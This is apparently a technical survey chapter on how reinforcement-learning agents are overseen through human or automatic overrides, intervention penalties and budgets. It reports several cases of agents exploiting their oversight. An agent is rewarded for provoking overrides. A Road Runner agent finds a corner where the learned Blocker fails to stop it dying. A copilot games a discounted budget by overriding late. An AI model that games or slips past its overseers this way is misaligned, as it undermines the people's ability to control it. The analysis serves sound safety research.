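One well-timed request per task achieved nearly as much as help at every step. The test had only 40 tasks, and the results for the medium and low penalties differ by a single task. At the low penalty, the agent asked twice as often as the calculation predicted, so a designer who can compute the effect of a penalty may still get a different number of requests in practice.

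Min and colleagues also tried an agent that asked for help whenever its estimated chance of success was low. It made between 1.0 and 1.8 requests per task and completed only 42.5 per cent of tasks. Help would briefly improve the situation, but then the small model would take over and get stuck, and the agent would ask again. A low chance of success is therefore a poor reason to intervene if the intervention doesn't change the outcome.

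### Blocking and penalising a learner

When a human can override a learning agent, the same inequality can give the agent an unwanted incentive to propose bad actions. Suppose the agent's best action is $a$, and the human would replace a sufficiently bad proposal with $a^h$. Proposing $a$ is worth $U(s,a)$, while proposing something bad enough to be overridden is worth $U(s,a^h) - \lambda$. If the human's action is better than the agent's by more than the penalty, the agent does best to provoke an override. The designer can prevent this by making the penalty larger than the most the human's help could be worth, or by excluding the benefit of that help from the agent's return.

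*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) used a very large penalty in an early experiment with three Atari games. A human checked each action before it took effect. If the action would cause a catastrophe, the human replaced it with a safe one and the agent received the penalty in place of the reward. The experimenters defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

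Two of the researchers oversaw the agent for about four and a half hours per game. They then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate their decisions, and it oversaw the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With blocking and penalties, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

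For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents that were still penalized for catastrophes but never blocked from causing them. They set the penalty 46 points above the best score any agent had achieved in Pong, and 15,000 points above it in Road Runner, so that nothing an agent gained from a catastrophe could outweigh the penalty. They couldn't do this in Space Invaders, because the training algorithm there clipped every reward to +1 or −1. The agents in Pong and Road Runner caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without penalties but never stopped entirely, although the threshold rule implies that they should have.

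At least in Pong, the trained agent kept proposing catastrophic actions because it forgot to avoid them. Saunders and colleagues measured how often it did so while the Blocker was there to stop it, and found a rate of 0.012 per episode. When they switched off learning, the rate fell to 0.003, and when they also made the agent always take its most probable action, it fell to zero. When the agent always took its most probable action but kept learning, the rate rose to 0.079. The probability of a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3 long after the agent had mastered the game. An agent that avoids an action no longer experiences the penalty for it, so further training can overwrite what it learned. The threshold rule assumes that the agent has correct values in every state, which a neural network that is still learning doesn't have.

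The penalty also made the human's work slower. In Space Invaders, the agent began each game on the left, learned not to shoot the left barrier, and then stayed beside it, so the overseers had no chance to block shots at the other two. They estimated that collecting enough examples would take 70 hours, and solved the problem by starting some games in the middle or on the right. In Pong, the overseers needed 120 examples of catastrophic actions. At first one action in 166 was catastrophic, so collecting the examples took a little over four hours at 0.8 seconds per action. A trained agent attempts a catastrophic action only about once in 100,000 actions, and at that rate 120 examples would take 110 days.

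The Blocker was reliable only where catastrophes were simple. In Road Runner, an early version failed after 16 million frames. The agent had found a corner of the screen where the Blocker didn't stop it from dying, and dying let it repeat the level and score more points. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled examples and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20 but not to zero.

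### Ending the episode at an override

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021), the size of the penalty hardly matters. The algorithm, SAILR, uses an automatic rule instead of a human overseer. When the rule overrides an action, a backup policy takes over to keep the system safe, but nothing it does counts toward the learner's return. In the learner's data, the overridden action leads to an absorbing state, one with no way out. The learner receives a reward of −1 for entering it and nothing afterwards.

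Task rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a policy that avoids overrides forever is worth at least 0, while an overridden action is worth −1. If the rule allows at least one action in every state, the best policy never triggers the rule. The same would be true with any negative number in place of −1. Designers can then use an ordinary learning algorithm instead of solving a constrained problem, which Wagener and colleagues consider less numerically stable.

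Most of what the learner loses in an override is future reward. If the rest of the episode would have been worth 50, the learner loses 51, including the fixed penalty of 1. If the rewards were ten times larger, it would lose 501, so the loss stays large relative to the rewards, unlike in the three-situation example. The method requires non-negative rewards. If each step had a reward of −0.05 and the agent had no prospect of success, it would gain by triggering the rule whenever more than about 20 steps remained.

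The rule works with an estimate, $\bar Q(s,a)$, of the discounted probability that the system will reach an unsafe state if the learner takes action $a$ and the backup policy $\mu$ acts from then on. It overrides the learner when

$$\bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\mu) > \eta,$$

that is, when the action is riskier than the backup policy's own choice by more than a threshold $\eta$. If a state is so dangerous that the backup policy can't help, the difference is small and the rule leaves the learner alone.

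Wagener and colleagues prove two bounds for the learned policy $\hat\pi$ once the rule is no longer there to protect it. In slightly simplified form they are

$$
\begin{aligned}
V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) &\le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P(\pi^*) + \varepsilon,\\
F(\hat\pi) &\le \bar Q(\mu) + \frac{\sigma+\eta}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon .
\end{aligned}
$$

The first bound limits how far the learned policy's expected return $V$ can fall below that of another policy $\pi^*$, such as the best safe one. In this bound, $\varepsilon$ is how far the learning algorithm falls short of the optimum in the altered problem, and $P(\pi^*)$ is the discounted probability that the rule would override $\pi^*$ at some point. The multiplier on $P(\pi^*)$ is large because an overridden policy can lose all its remaining reward, up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, and also receives the penalty of 1.

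With a discount of 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. If the rule would override the best policy with probability 0.05, the learner may lose up to 10 points. At a probability of 0.5, the bound on the loss reaches 100, the entire possible return, so it guarantees nothing. The rule causes this loss, so more training doesn't remove it. For example, if the fastest safe route goes through a narrow gap and the rule always intervenes there, the learner never finds out what is beyond the gap.

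The second bound concerns safety. $F(\hat\pi)$ is the discounted probability that the learned policy reaches an unsafe state, and $\bar Q(\mu)$ is the estimated risk of using the backup policy from the start. The term $\sigma$ allows for risk estimates that are too optimistic. Each step can add $\sigma + \eta$ to the risk, and dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives the discounted total over the episode. With the same discount and perfect estimates, a threshold of 0.001 raises the bound by 0.1. Even a threshold of 0.01 raises it by 1, which makes the bound useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering the threshold improves the safety bound but worsens the reward bound, because the rule then overrides more of the best policy's actions.

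Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR in two simulations. In one, a point robot earned reward for moving fast along a circle but had to stay within a region smaller than the circle. In the other, a two-legged running robot called the half-cheetah earned reward for speed but had to keep one of its parts within a range of heights. They compared SAILR with three methods for constrained problems. On the point robot, SAILR earned more reward than all three, was safer after training and had fewer violations during training. On the half-cheetah, it earned about as much reward as Constrained Policy Optimization, the best known of the three, and had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training.

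In one version of the half-cheetah experiment, the rule stepped in when it predicted that the next action would take the robot outside a slightly narrower height range. There were no violations during training, but the learned policy was consistently unsafe without the rule. Wagener and colleagues think the robot could get into states where the rule overrode every available action. Once an override is unavoidable, the best the learner can do is collect reward before it happens. Versions that planned several steps ahead did not have this problem.

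### Learning from overrides alone

SAILR needs a task reward and an estimate of risk. Many robot tasks have neither, but have a person who can see when something is going wrong. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) removes the task reward and uses interventions as the only reward signal. The action just before each intervention gets a reward of −1, and every other action gets 0. The human may then control the robot for a few steps, and an off-policy algorithm learns from both the robot's and the human's actions.

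The motivation for the penalty is that people often recognise a mistake more easily than they correct it. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision isn't giving a good demonstration of driving. A car trained to copy the driver would learn to brake at the last moment, whereas penalising each intervention gives it an incentive to stay out of such situations.

The method assumes that the timing of interventions carries information. Luo and colleagues model a human who judges actions by one policy and acts by another, possibly much worse one. If $Q^{\text{ref}}$ is the action value by which the human judges, the human intervenes with a high probability, such as 0.95, when

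$$Q^{\text{ref}}(s,a^h) > Q^{\text{ref}}(s,a^a) + \delta,$$

and with the remaining low probability otherwise. This is the copilot's threshold rule with the human on the other side, and $\delta$ is how much loss the human will tolerate before stepping in. Since 0 is the highest reward there is, a robot that doesn't move does as well as possible unless the human also intervenes when it idles.

The main theorem limits how far the learned policy $\tilde\pi$ can fall short of the best one:

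$$V(\pi^{\text{best}}) - V(\tilde\pi) \le \min\{V(\pi^{\text{best}}) - V(\pi^{\text{ref}}),\; V(\pi^{\text{best}}) - V(\pi^h)\} + \frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\pi^{\text{ref}}$ is the policy the human judges by, $\pi^h$ is the policy the human acts by, and $\epsilon$ measures how often the learner's actions differ from theirs. The corresponding bound for DAgger, the standard method of copying a human's corrections, contains only the gap for $\pi^h$. Someone who judges driving well but drives poorly should therefore be a better teacher under RLIF than under DAgger.

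The proof supports this less well than it appears to. It assumes that the human would not object to their own actions, and it shows that the learned policy's value is within $\delta\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the values of both $\pi^{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi^h$, so those two values can differ by at most twice that amount. If the human's tolerance is small, the theorem covers only people who act about as well as they judge, who are not the people the method could help most.

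The case for RLIF therefore rests mainly on experiments. Luo and colleagues used trained programs of varying skill in place of the human on three simulated tasks: a robot hand turning a pen, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper. The scores below are success rates for the pen task, and for the other two tasks 100 is the score of a reference expert. HG-DAgger is a version of DAgger in which the human decides when to take over.

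| Task | Skill of the program that intervenes | RLIF | RLIF with random timing | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walker | about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walker | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopper | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

The walker learned to match the reference expert with interventions from a program that could barely walk, but those interventions were timed using the values of a policy at the 110 level. When Luo and colleagues instead used values from a policy at the 60 level, the walker's score fell from 103 to 67, and with a policy at the 10 level it fell to 34. The result depends on judging when to intervene far better than the intervener can control the walker, and it is unclear how often real people can do this.

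The hopper's score of 75 with random timing is also odd, since random interventions carry no information about mistakes. Perhaps the algorithm learned from its starting data, which included 50 expert demonstrations with no rewards of −1. When the intervening program was very good, copying it could work as well as RLIF. On the walker, for example, a version of HG-DAgger with frequent random takeovers scored 113.

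With a real person and a real robot arm, the method learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in 20 minutes, and succeeded in all 20 test trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95 per cent success. Both tasks take at most 50 actions over five seconds, so each −1 penalty comes soon after the action that led to it.

Later papers have questioned the timing of interventions more than the idea of using them as a reward. In *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), two operators watched 100 videos of robot failures five times each and marked when they would step in. More than half of the interventions differed in timing by over a third of a second between viewings. For one operator, 13 per cent differed by more than three seconds. Luo and colleagues' robot, which takes ten actions per second, would take 30 actions in three seconds.

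Zhang and colleagues keep the −1 before each intervention but add a reward of 10 for completing the task. They train the critic to predict the range of returns an action might lead to, and the robot picks actions whose bad outcomes are least bad. In a simulated task of arranging boxes, their method succeeded 94 per cent of the time and clearly outperformed RLIF. RLIF also did poorly at plugging in a real USB connector, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to late or mistaken interventions when the operator couldn't see the plug well. *MILE* (2025), which learns from a handful of takeovers by modelling how people decide to intervene, reports that imitation-based methods did somewhat better than RLIF in its simulations. A reward of −1 contains much less information than a demonstration, so RLIF may need more interventions than *MILE* allowed.

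Other methods learn from overrides without using a fixed penalty. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) trains the critic to assign a positive value to the human's action and a negative value to the action the human overrode, then spreads these values to the other steps without using any reward. The method therefore has no task reward to weigh a penalty against.

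Explicit penalties are still used when there is a task reward. *UniIntervene* (2026) starts from an objective in which each step under human control reduces the return by a fixed weight, and trains a separate module to decide when to intervene so that the human has to less often. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), credits RLIF with showing that corrections needn't be nearly optimal, but keeps the human only as a safety backstop. *ReF-HIL* (2026) points out that when a task reward is combined with human rescues, a success that the human brought about can raise the estimated value of the mistake before it. The designer also has to choose again how heavily to penalize interventions relative to delay and task success. On Zhang and colleagues' real robots, each ordinary step carries a penalty of 0.05, the penalty for an intervention equals that for 20 steps of delay, and the reward for completing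 the task offsets ten interventions.

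## Intervention budgets as averages and as hard caps

A designer who prefers a budget to a penalty can set up a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). With $c_t$ as the cost at step $t$ and $d$ as the budget, the agent solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\Bigr] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t\Bigr] \le d .$$

With the mismatch cost, the constraint limits the expected number of interventions in an episode of $T$ steps. The expectation averages over everything that varies between episodes, such as the starting position and the human's choices. Tan and colleagues use this constrained problem for one of their copilots and solve it by adjusting the penalty during training.

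### Counts, rates and discounted sums

A budget can also limit the intervention rate, limit a discounted sum of interventions, or cap the number in every single episode:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{rate:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t c_t\Bigr] \le \rho\,\mathbb{E}[T],\\
\text{discounted sum:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Bigr] \le d_\gamma,\\
\text{hard cap:}\quad & \Pr\Bigl(\sum_t c_t \le d\Bigr) = 1 .
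\end{aligned}
$$

A rate is easy to explain to a user. Tan and colleagues translate a rate of 0.1 as "I do not want to lose control more than 10% of the time". If all episodes have the same length, a rate is equivalent to an average count. Otherwise it allows more interventions in longer episodes, which gives the copilot some incentive to prolong them. For example, 20 interventions exceed a limit of 0.1 in a 100-step episode but not in a 200-step one. A rate is the natural choice for a machine that runs all day without separate episodes, because any fixed count would eventually run out. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) studies how agents can learn under such long-run limits.

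A discounted limit is convenient because a critic can estimate future interventions the same way as future reward, but discounting gives late interventions little weight. With a discount of 0.99, an intervention at the first step counts as 1, one 100 steps later as 0.37, and one 500 steps later as 0.007.

Suppose a designer wants at most 50 interventions in an episode of 1,000 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, 50 evenly spaced interventions would have a discounted sum of about 5, so the designer sets the limit at 5. The copilot can stay within that limit by leaving the human alone for 300 steps and then overriding them at all the remaining 700, for a discounted sum of about 4.9.

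*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) warns that discounting in robotics can cause a large and dangerous departure from the true cost. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* (2024) reports that most safe reinforcement learning benchmarks state their limits as undiscounted sums over finite episodes, and that a standard method for estimating changes in these sums fails even in simple environments.

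Tan and colleagues leave discounting out of their constraint because they think a longer episode shouldn't permit more interventions. But in training they replace the intervention count with a fixed rate, so longer episodes do permit more. A rate of 0.1 allows 20 interventions in 200 steps and 100 in 1,000 steps.

### An average of four and a cap of four

Suppose half of all episodes contain no dangerous moments and the other half contain eight. Correcting each dangerous moment takes one intervention and is worth 10 points.

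With an average budget of 4, the copilot can correct all eight moments in every dangerous episode. It earns 80 points in each of these and doesn't intervene in the quiet episodes, which make up the other half, so it averages four interventions and 40 points per episode. With a hard cap of 4, it can correct only four of the eight moments, so it earns 40 points in each dangerous episode and averages 20 per episode. It uses only two interventions per episode on average, but can't carry the unused ones over from a quiet episode to a dangerous one. It would need a cap of 8 to average 40 points.

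Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare seven kinds of limit in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* and conclude that limits that must hold with certainty usually give more safety but less reward.

The average budget yields more reward in the example, but anyone flying a dangerous episode loses control eight times, twice the stated budget. The average is also 4 if half the pilots never need help and the other half need it eight times in every episode, although no pilot gets four interventions.

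Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured this gap in simulated robots trained with an average budget of 25 violations per episode. They ran each final policy for 100 episodes and averaged the ten worst. On a task where a robot drives to a goal among hazards, policies trained with Constrained Policy Optimization averaged 19 violations per episode, but 139 in the worst tenth. Across three navigation tasks and five standard algorithms, the worst tenth averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget, although many of those policies also exceeded the budget on average. The budget limited safety violations rather than overrides, but a limit on average overrides has the same form and would constrain the worst episodes no more tightly.

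### Why a cap needs a memory

To respect a cap and still make good use of it, a copilot has to know how many interventions it has already made. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) show this in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* with a two-action problem. Going left earns one point and causes one unit of damage, and going right ends the episode.

With a cap of 5, the best plan is to go left five times and then right. A policy that depends only on the current state can't follow this plan, because the state is the same every time. If it goes left with any positive probability, it will sometimes go left more than five times, so the only such policy that never exceeds the cap goes right immediately and earns nothing.

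A policy can meet an average limit of 5 without keeping track of the damage so far. If it goes left with probability 5/6 each time, it causes five units of damage on average, but the total exceeds 5 in about a third of episodes.

Castellano and colleagues solve the problem by adding the remaining budget to the state. Tan and colleagues do the same for interventions.

### The budget method

Tan and colleagues give the copilot a whole number of interventions, $b$, at the start of each episode. Every step then goes as follows:

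1. The human chooses an action $a^h$.
2. The copilot receives the state $[s, a^h, b]$ and proposes an action $a^a$.
3. If $a^a$ differs from $a^h$ and $b$ is above zero, the copilot's action reaches the environment and $b$ falls by one.
4. In all other cases the human's action reaches the environment. Once $b$ is zero, this happens whatever the copilot proposes.

The cap holds because each override uses one unit of the budget and nothing adds units during the episode. It doesn't depend on what the copilot has learned, so it holds from the first training episode, with an unfamiliar pilot, and with a badly trained network. Tan and colleagues give a loop with the same rule for use after training, but it sets the budget once and then runs indefinitely. If a game has no clear episodes, somebody has to decide when to refill the budget.

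In Lunar Lander, a budget of 50 allows only one second of continuous override. Tan and colleagues tried budgets from 0 to 1,000. A budget of 1,000 sets no limit, since an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps.

The copilot still has to learn when to spend its units. Let $W_b(s,a)$ be the return it can expect if action $a$ reaches the environment and $b$ units remain afterwards. A copilot with $b$ units gets $W_{b-1}(s,a)$ if it intervenes with action $a$, and $W_b(s,a^h)$ if it lets the human's action through. It should therefore intervene when

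$$\max_a W_{b-1}(s,a) - W_{b-1}(s,a^h) \;>\; W_b(s,a^h) - W_{b-1}(s,a^h).$$

The left side is the gain from correcting the human now, and the right side is the value of saving that unit of budget for later. This is the rule for a fixed penalty, except that the right side changes during the episode. It is usually high when few units remain and the human is likely to need help, and it falls to zero when the human needs no help for the rest of the episode.

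Suppose the copilot has one unit of its intervention budget left and the craft is drifting. Using the unit to correct the drift would gain 4 points. If a near-crash will follow with probability 0.6, and preventing it would gain 10 points, saving the unit is worth 6 points on average, so the copilot should hold back. If the probability is 0.3, saving the unit is worth only 3 points, so the copilot should correct the drift.

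Discounting weakens the incentive to save budget for later. With Tan and colleagues' discount of 0.99 for Lunar Lander, preventing a near-crash that is sure to happen 100 steps ahead is worth only 3.7 points now, so the copilot would use its last unit of budget on the drift. For their other test game, Super Mario Bros., the discount was 0.9. A mistake 50 steps ahead then counts for about half a per cent of its value, so a copilot trained that way has hardly any reason to save.

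### The penalty for trying again

Tan and colleagues add a penalty $\lambda$ when the copilot tries to intervene after its budget has run out. In their text and reward equation, the penalty applies when $b = 0$ and $a^a \neq a^h$, where $b$ is the budget before the copilot acts.

When the budget is zero, however, their printed pseudocode replaces the copilot's proposal with the human's action before checking whether the two differ. By then they are always the same, so the algorithm never penalizes attempts to intervene after the budget has run out. It penalizes only the last permitted intervention, which takes $b$ from 1 to 0.

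The cap holds in both versions. In the printed pseudocode, a copilot with a budget of 50 can make 49 interventions without penalty and one with a penalty of $\lambda$. That penalty would matter more with a budget of 1 than with 50. The published code would show which version produced the results. Storing the original proposal before overwriting it would correct the mistake.

Even the version in the text should make little difference once the copilot has learned well. At $b = 0$, the human's action will be executed anyway, so the copilot can avoid the penalty by proposing that action. Its incentive to save units comes from being unable to help without them.

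### Blocking an action and punishing it

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds the remaining budget to the state, for any kind of cost. If the agent exceeds the budget, a large fixed penalty replaces its ordinary reward at every step from then on. Only an infinite penalty would rule out overspending, so in practice the cap holds approximately at best. Tetteh and Fleming tried this approach on their hazard task, and none of the versions they measured kept the worst tenth of episodes within the budget.

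A copilot can always stay within a hard cap on interventions, because letting the human's command through uses none of its budget. A robot that has used up its allowance of collisions may have no way to avoid another one.

Sootla and colleagues also start training episodes with different budgets, so that one agent learns to work with all of them. Tan and colleagues trained separate copilots for each budget. Their copilots also receive $b$ as an input, so training with random starting budgets might let a player change the budget without retraining.

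The same blocking rule makes little sense when a human overrides the agent. In the driving lesson, an instructor who had already taken the wheel fifty times would not be allowed to take it at the next near-collision.

### Fixing the result and minimising the help

Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, reverse the problem. Their copilot has to reach a target return and should change the human's commands as little as possible on the way. It executes $a^h + a^r$, the human's action plus a correction, and solves

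$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[\lVert a^r \rVert\bigr] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi) > R_{\min},$$

where $J$ is the expected discounted return and $R_{\min}$ is the target. The objective measures the size of corrections rather than their number, which suits continuous controls.

The reward behind $J$ leaves out the pilot's goal. It penalises crashing and flying out of bounds, with a small penalty for fuel use in Lunar Lander, and extra terms encourage slow, level flight. The pilot remains responsible for reaching the goal. Schaff and Walter could therefore use the same copilot for landing and for Lunar Reacher, a variant in which the pilot flies to a target in the air.

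Training took 100 million steps, which at 50 steps per second would require more than three weeks of continuous flying from a human pilot, so Schaff and Walter used surrogate pilots. They recorded nine novices playing Lunar Lander and trained a neural network to imitate each one. The imitators flew badly, but they made human-like mistakes. For comparison, Schaff and Walter trained other copilots with a laggy pilot, which repeats its previous action 80 per cent of the time, and a noisy pilot, which acts at random half the time. They then tested each pairing for 1,000 episodes. The table gives the percentage of successful landings and then of crashes.

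| Copilot trained with | Laggy pilot flying | Noisy pilot flying | Imitators flying |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copilot | 39 / 57 | 20 / 79 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Laggy pilot | 55 / 40 | 49 / 50 | 0.9 / 98.8 |
| Noisy pilot | 83 / 7 | 87 / 4 | 14.7 / 48.1 |
| Imitators | 62 / 29 | 60 / 16 | 0.3 / 1.5 |

Only the copilot trained with the imitators stopped them from crashing. It met its constraint, which was to keep the craft safe, but the imitators landed no more often than before.

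The same thing happened in a second simulation, where a pilot had to fly a drone to a floating target. The copilot trained with the laggy pilot cut that pilot's crash rate from 23 to 1 per cent, but also cut the pilot's success rate from 68 to 6 per cent. Minimising corrections should discourage a copilot from holding the drone back, but the constraint does not reward it for letting the pilot reach the target.

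Sixteen participants played Lunar Lander and Lunar Reacher with the imitator-trained copilot and with a placebo that changed nothing, without knowing which one they were using. With the copilot, they landed successfully about 90 per cent of the time, and every participant's success rate rose significantly in both games. They also rated the copilot as more responsive than the placebo, even though the placebo carried out every command exactly. Chaubey and colleagues similarly found that a robot seemed to follow people more accurately when a controller was correcting them.

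Another sixteen people flew the drone. The copilot significantly raised the success rate for seven of them and lowered the crash rate for eleven. It often stabilised the drone against the user's commands, so more attempts ran out of time. Schaff and Walter report successes, crashes, reward and ratings, but not the size of the corrections, so it's hard to tell how close the copilot came to giving only the help that was needed.

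Sha and colleagues later built their residual copilot on the same idea, but they regularise its actions with reward terms instead of using a target return. Their simulated operator looks up the most similar recorded commands, because networks trained to imitate people from little data become unreliable when the copilot takes the robot somewhere new.

### What the user has to know

To set an average budget, a user needs to know roughly how many corrections a typical episode requires. Setting a cap requires the same knowledge about bad episodes, and Tan and colleagues admit that a good value can be hard to estimate. In their tests, the budget method did very badly with a laggy pilot, whose games last longest. Setting a rate requires the least knowledge of the task, since it depends on how much intervention the user will tolerate.

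To set a target return, the user must know what the scores mean and which ones this pilot could reach with help. Tan and colleagues raise this objection to Schaff and Walter's method, and it seems fair for Lunar Lander, where a single score combines crashes, fuel use and how the craft is flown. The target would be much clearer with a simpler reward. If a crash scored −1 and everything else 0, without discounting, a target of −0.01 would mean one crash in a hundred episodes. Many designers would find that easier to choose than a number of overrides.

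### When no policy can meet the limit

A copilot that can pass on the human's command unchanged can meet any intervention budget by never intervening. The theory of constrained problems usually assumes that some policy satisfies the limit with room to spare. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) calls this assumption mild because designers usually know such a policy in advance. Never intervening is such a policy whenever the budget is above zero. A budget that is too small therefore lowers performance but never makes the problem infeasible.

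Schaff and Walter's algorithm gives a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$ to keeping corrections small and $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ to the return, and it raises the multiplier $\lambda$ for as long as the return is below target. If no copilot can reach the target, $\lambda$ keeps rising, and by $\lambda = 99$ the weight on small corrections is 1 per cent. A user who asks for too high a return will therefore get a copilot that practically ignores their input.

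Even if the copilot can eventually meet the target, it can't at first because it hasn't learned to fly yet. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) makes the same point about minimum rewards in general. This rules out training methods that have to start within the limit, and the multiplier can grow very large before the agent meets the target.

When a human can override the agent, even a limit on overrides may be impossible. Castellano and colleagues define the minimal budget $k_*(s,a)$ as the smallest cap that an agent can be certain to respect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It satisfies

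$$k_*(s,a) = \max_{s'}\Bigl[D(s,a,s') + \min_{a'} k_*(s',a')\Bigr],$$

where the maximum covers every next state that could occur, and $D$ is 1 if the move to $s'$ could cause a unit of damage and 0 otherwise. The formula assumes the worst possible outcome at each step and the best choice of action after it. Only the possibility of damage matters and not its probability, so an agent can learn the minimal budget from relatively few samples.

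A hard cap is very demanding if each step under the instructor's control counts as one unit of damage. An instructor who is nervous or makes mistakes might take over at any step, however well the agent drives. The minimal budget, meaning the smallest feasible cap, is then the number of steps in the episode. A smaller average budget could still be feasible if such takeovers are rare.

*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives a way to check before training whether an average limit can be met, by optimising the constrained quantity alone. For Schaff and Walter's problem, that means training a copilot to maximise return regardless of the size of its corrections, then setting the target return below what that copilot achieves. If a limit turns out to be impossible to meet, the method in *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision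 Processes* (2024) can still find a policy that comes as close as possible to meeting it.

In the driving lesson, checking whether a budget is feasible means training an agent only to avoid takeovers. The agent may meet the budget by staying parked, so a feasible budget may still be too small to allow useful driving.

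## Lagrangian relaxation and the price of an intervention

An average budget sets an acceptable number of interventions but doesn't specify how to train a copilot to keep to it. The usual method turns the budget back into a penalty, then raises or lowers the penalty during training until the copilot intervenes about as often as the budget allows. This adjustable penalty is a Lagrange multiplier. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trace its use in constrained Markov decision processes to work by Altman in the late 1990s.

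### From a budget to a price

Let $R(\pi)$ be the task reward that a copilot with policy $\pi$ can expect in an episode, and $C(\pi)$ the number of interventions it can expect to make. With a budget of $d$, the Lagrangian is

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = R(\pi) + \lambda\,\bigl(d - C(\pi)\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0 .$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ works like a price. The copilot pays $\lambda$ for each intervention and gets $\lambda d$ back whatever it does. Since the refund is the same for every policy, the best policy at a given $\lambda$ is the one that a fixed penalty of $\lambda$ would produce. The value of the Lagrangian under that policy is the dual function,

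$$g(\lambda) = \max_\pi \mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda).$$

The dual function is an upper bound on the task reward of any copilot that keeps to the budget. For such a copilot's policy, $d - C(\pi)$ is zero or more, so the Lagrangian is at least as high as the task reward. The dual function is the maximum of the Lagrangian over all policies, so it is at least as high too. This is called a relaxation because it allows policies that exceed the budget but penalizes the excess. The best Lagrange multiplier is the one that gives the lowest upper bound.

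In the earlier example, stepping in was worth 10 points at each of two near-crashes, 4 points at each of five drifts, and 1 point at each of twenty moments of wasted fuel. With an average budget of 4, the dual function is

$$g(\lambda) = 4\lambda + 2\max(10-\lambda,0) + 5\max(4-\lambda,0) + 20\max(1-\lambda,0).$$

| Price | Interventions per episode | Points gained | Dual function |
|---|---|---|---|
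| 0 | 27 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 27 | 60 | 48.5 |
| 2 | 7 | 40 | 34 |
| 4 | anything from 2 to 7 | 20 to 40 | 28 |
| 5 | 2 | 20 | 30 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 48 |

The lowest value is 28, at a price of 4, so no copilot that averages four interventions can gain more than 28 points. A copilot gains exactly 28 if it intervenes at both near-crashes, for 20 points, and at two fifths of the drifts, for another 8.

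The price also measures how much reward one more intervention per episode would add. Here, it would correct one more drift, worth 4 points. If the budget were 10, an extra intervention would only save fuel, and the best price would be 1. With a budget of 30, the copilot could fix everything and have interventions left over, so the price would be 0. A designer can therefore use the multiplier after training to estimate how much the budget reduces reward.

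### Adjusting the price during training

At any price where the copilot has a single best policy, the slope of the dual function is $d - C$, the budget minus the interventions that policy makes. Moving the multiplier against the slope gives the standard update,

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl\{0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(C - d)\bigr\},$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. The price rises when the copilot exceeds the budget and falls when it stays below it.

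Suppose the price starts at 0, the step size is 0.1, and the copilot learns the best policy for each price before the price changes again. It first makes 27 interventions, which is 23 too many, so the price goes to 2.3. It then makes 7, which is 3 too many, and the price climbs by 0.3 at a time until it reaches 4.1. At that price the copilot corrects only the near-crashes, which puts it 2 below its budget, so the price drops to 3.9 and the drift corrections come back. From then on the price hovers around 4. Over many updates the copilot makes 7 interventions two fifths of the time and 2 the rest of the time, which averages 4, but the final copilot makes either 7 or 2.

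In practice, the multiplier changes before the copilot has learned the best policy for its current value. The convergence proofs for these methods assume that the multiplier changes much more slowly than the policy, but Stooke and colleagues point out that a slow multiplier can let many policies exceed the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

The maximum in the update matters when the budget is larger than the copilot needs. With a budget of 30, the copilot makes at most 27 useful interventions even at a price of zero, so without the maximum the price would drop below zero. A negative price would reward the copilot for intervening, and it would start overruling the pilot even where doing so gains nothing.

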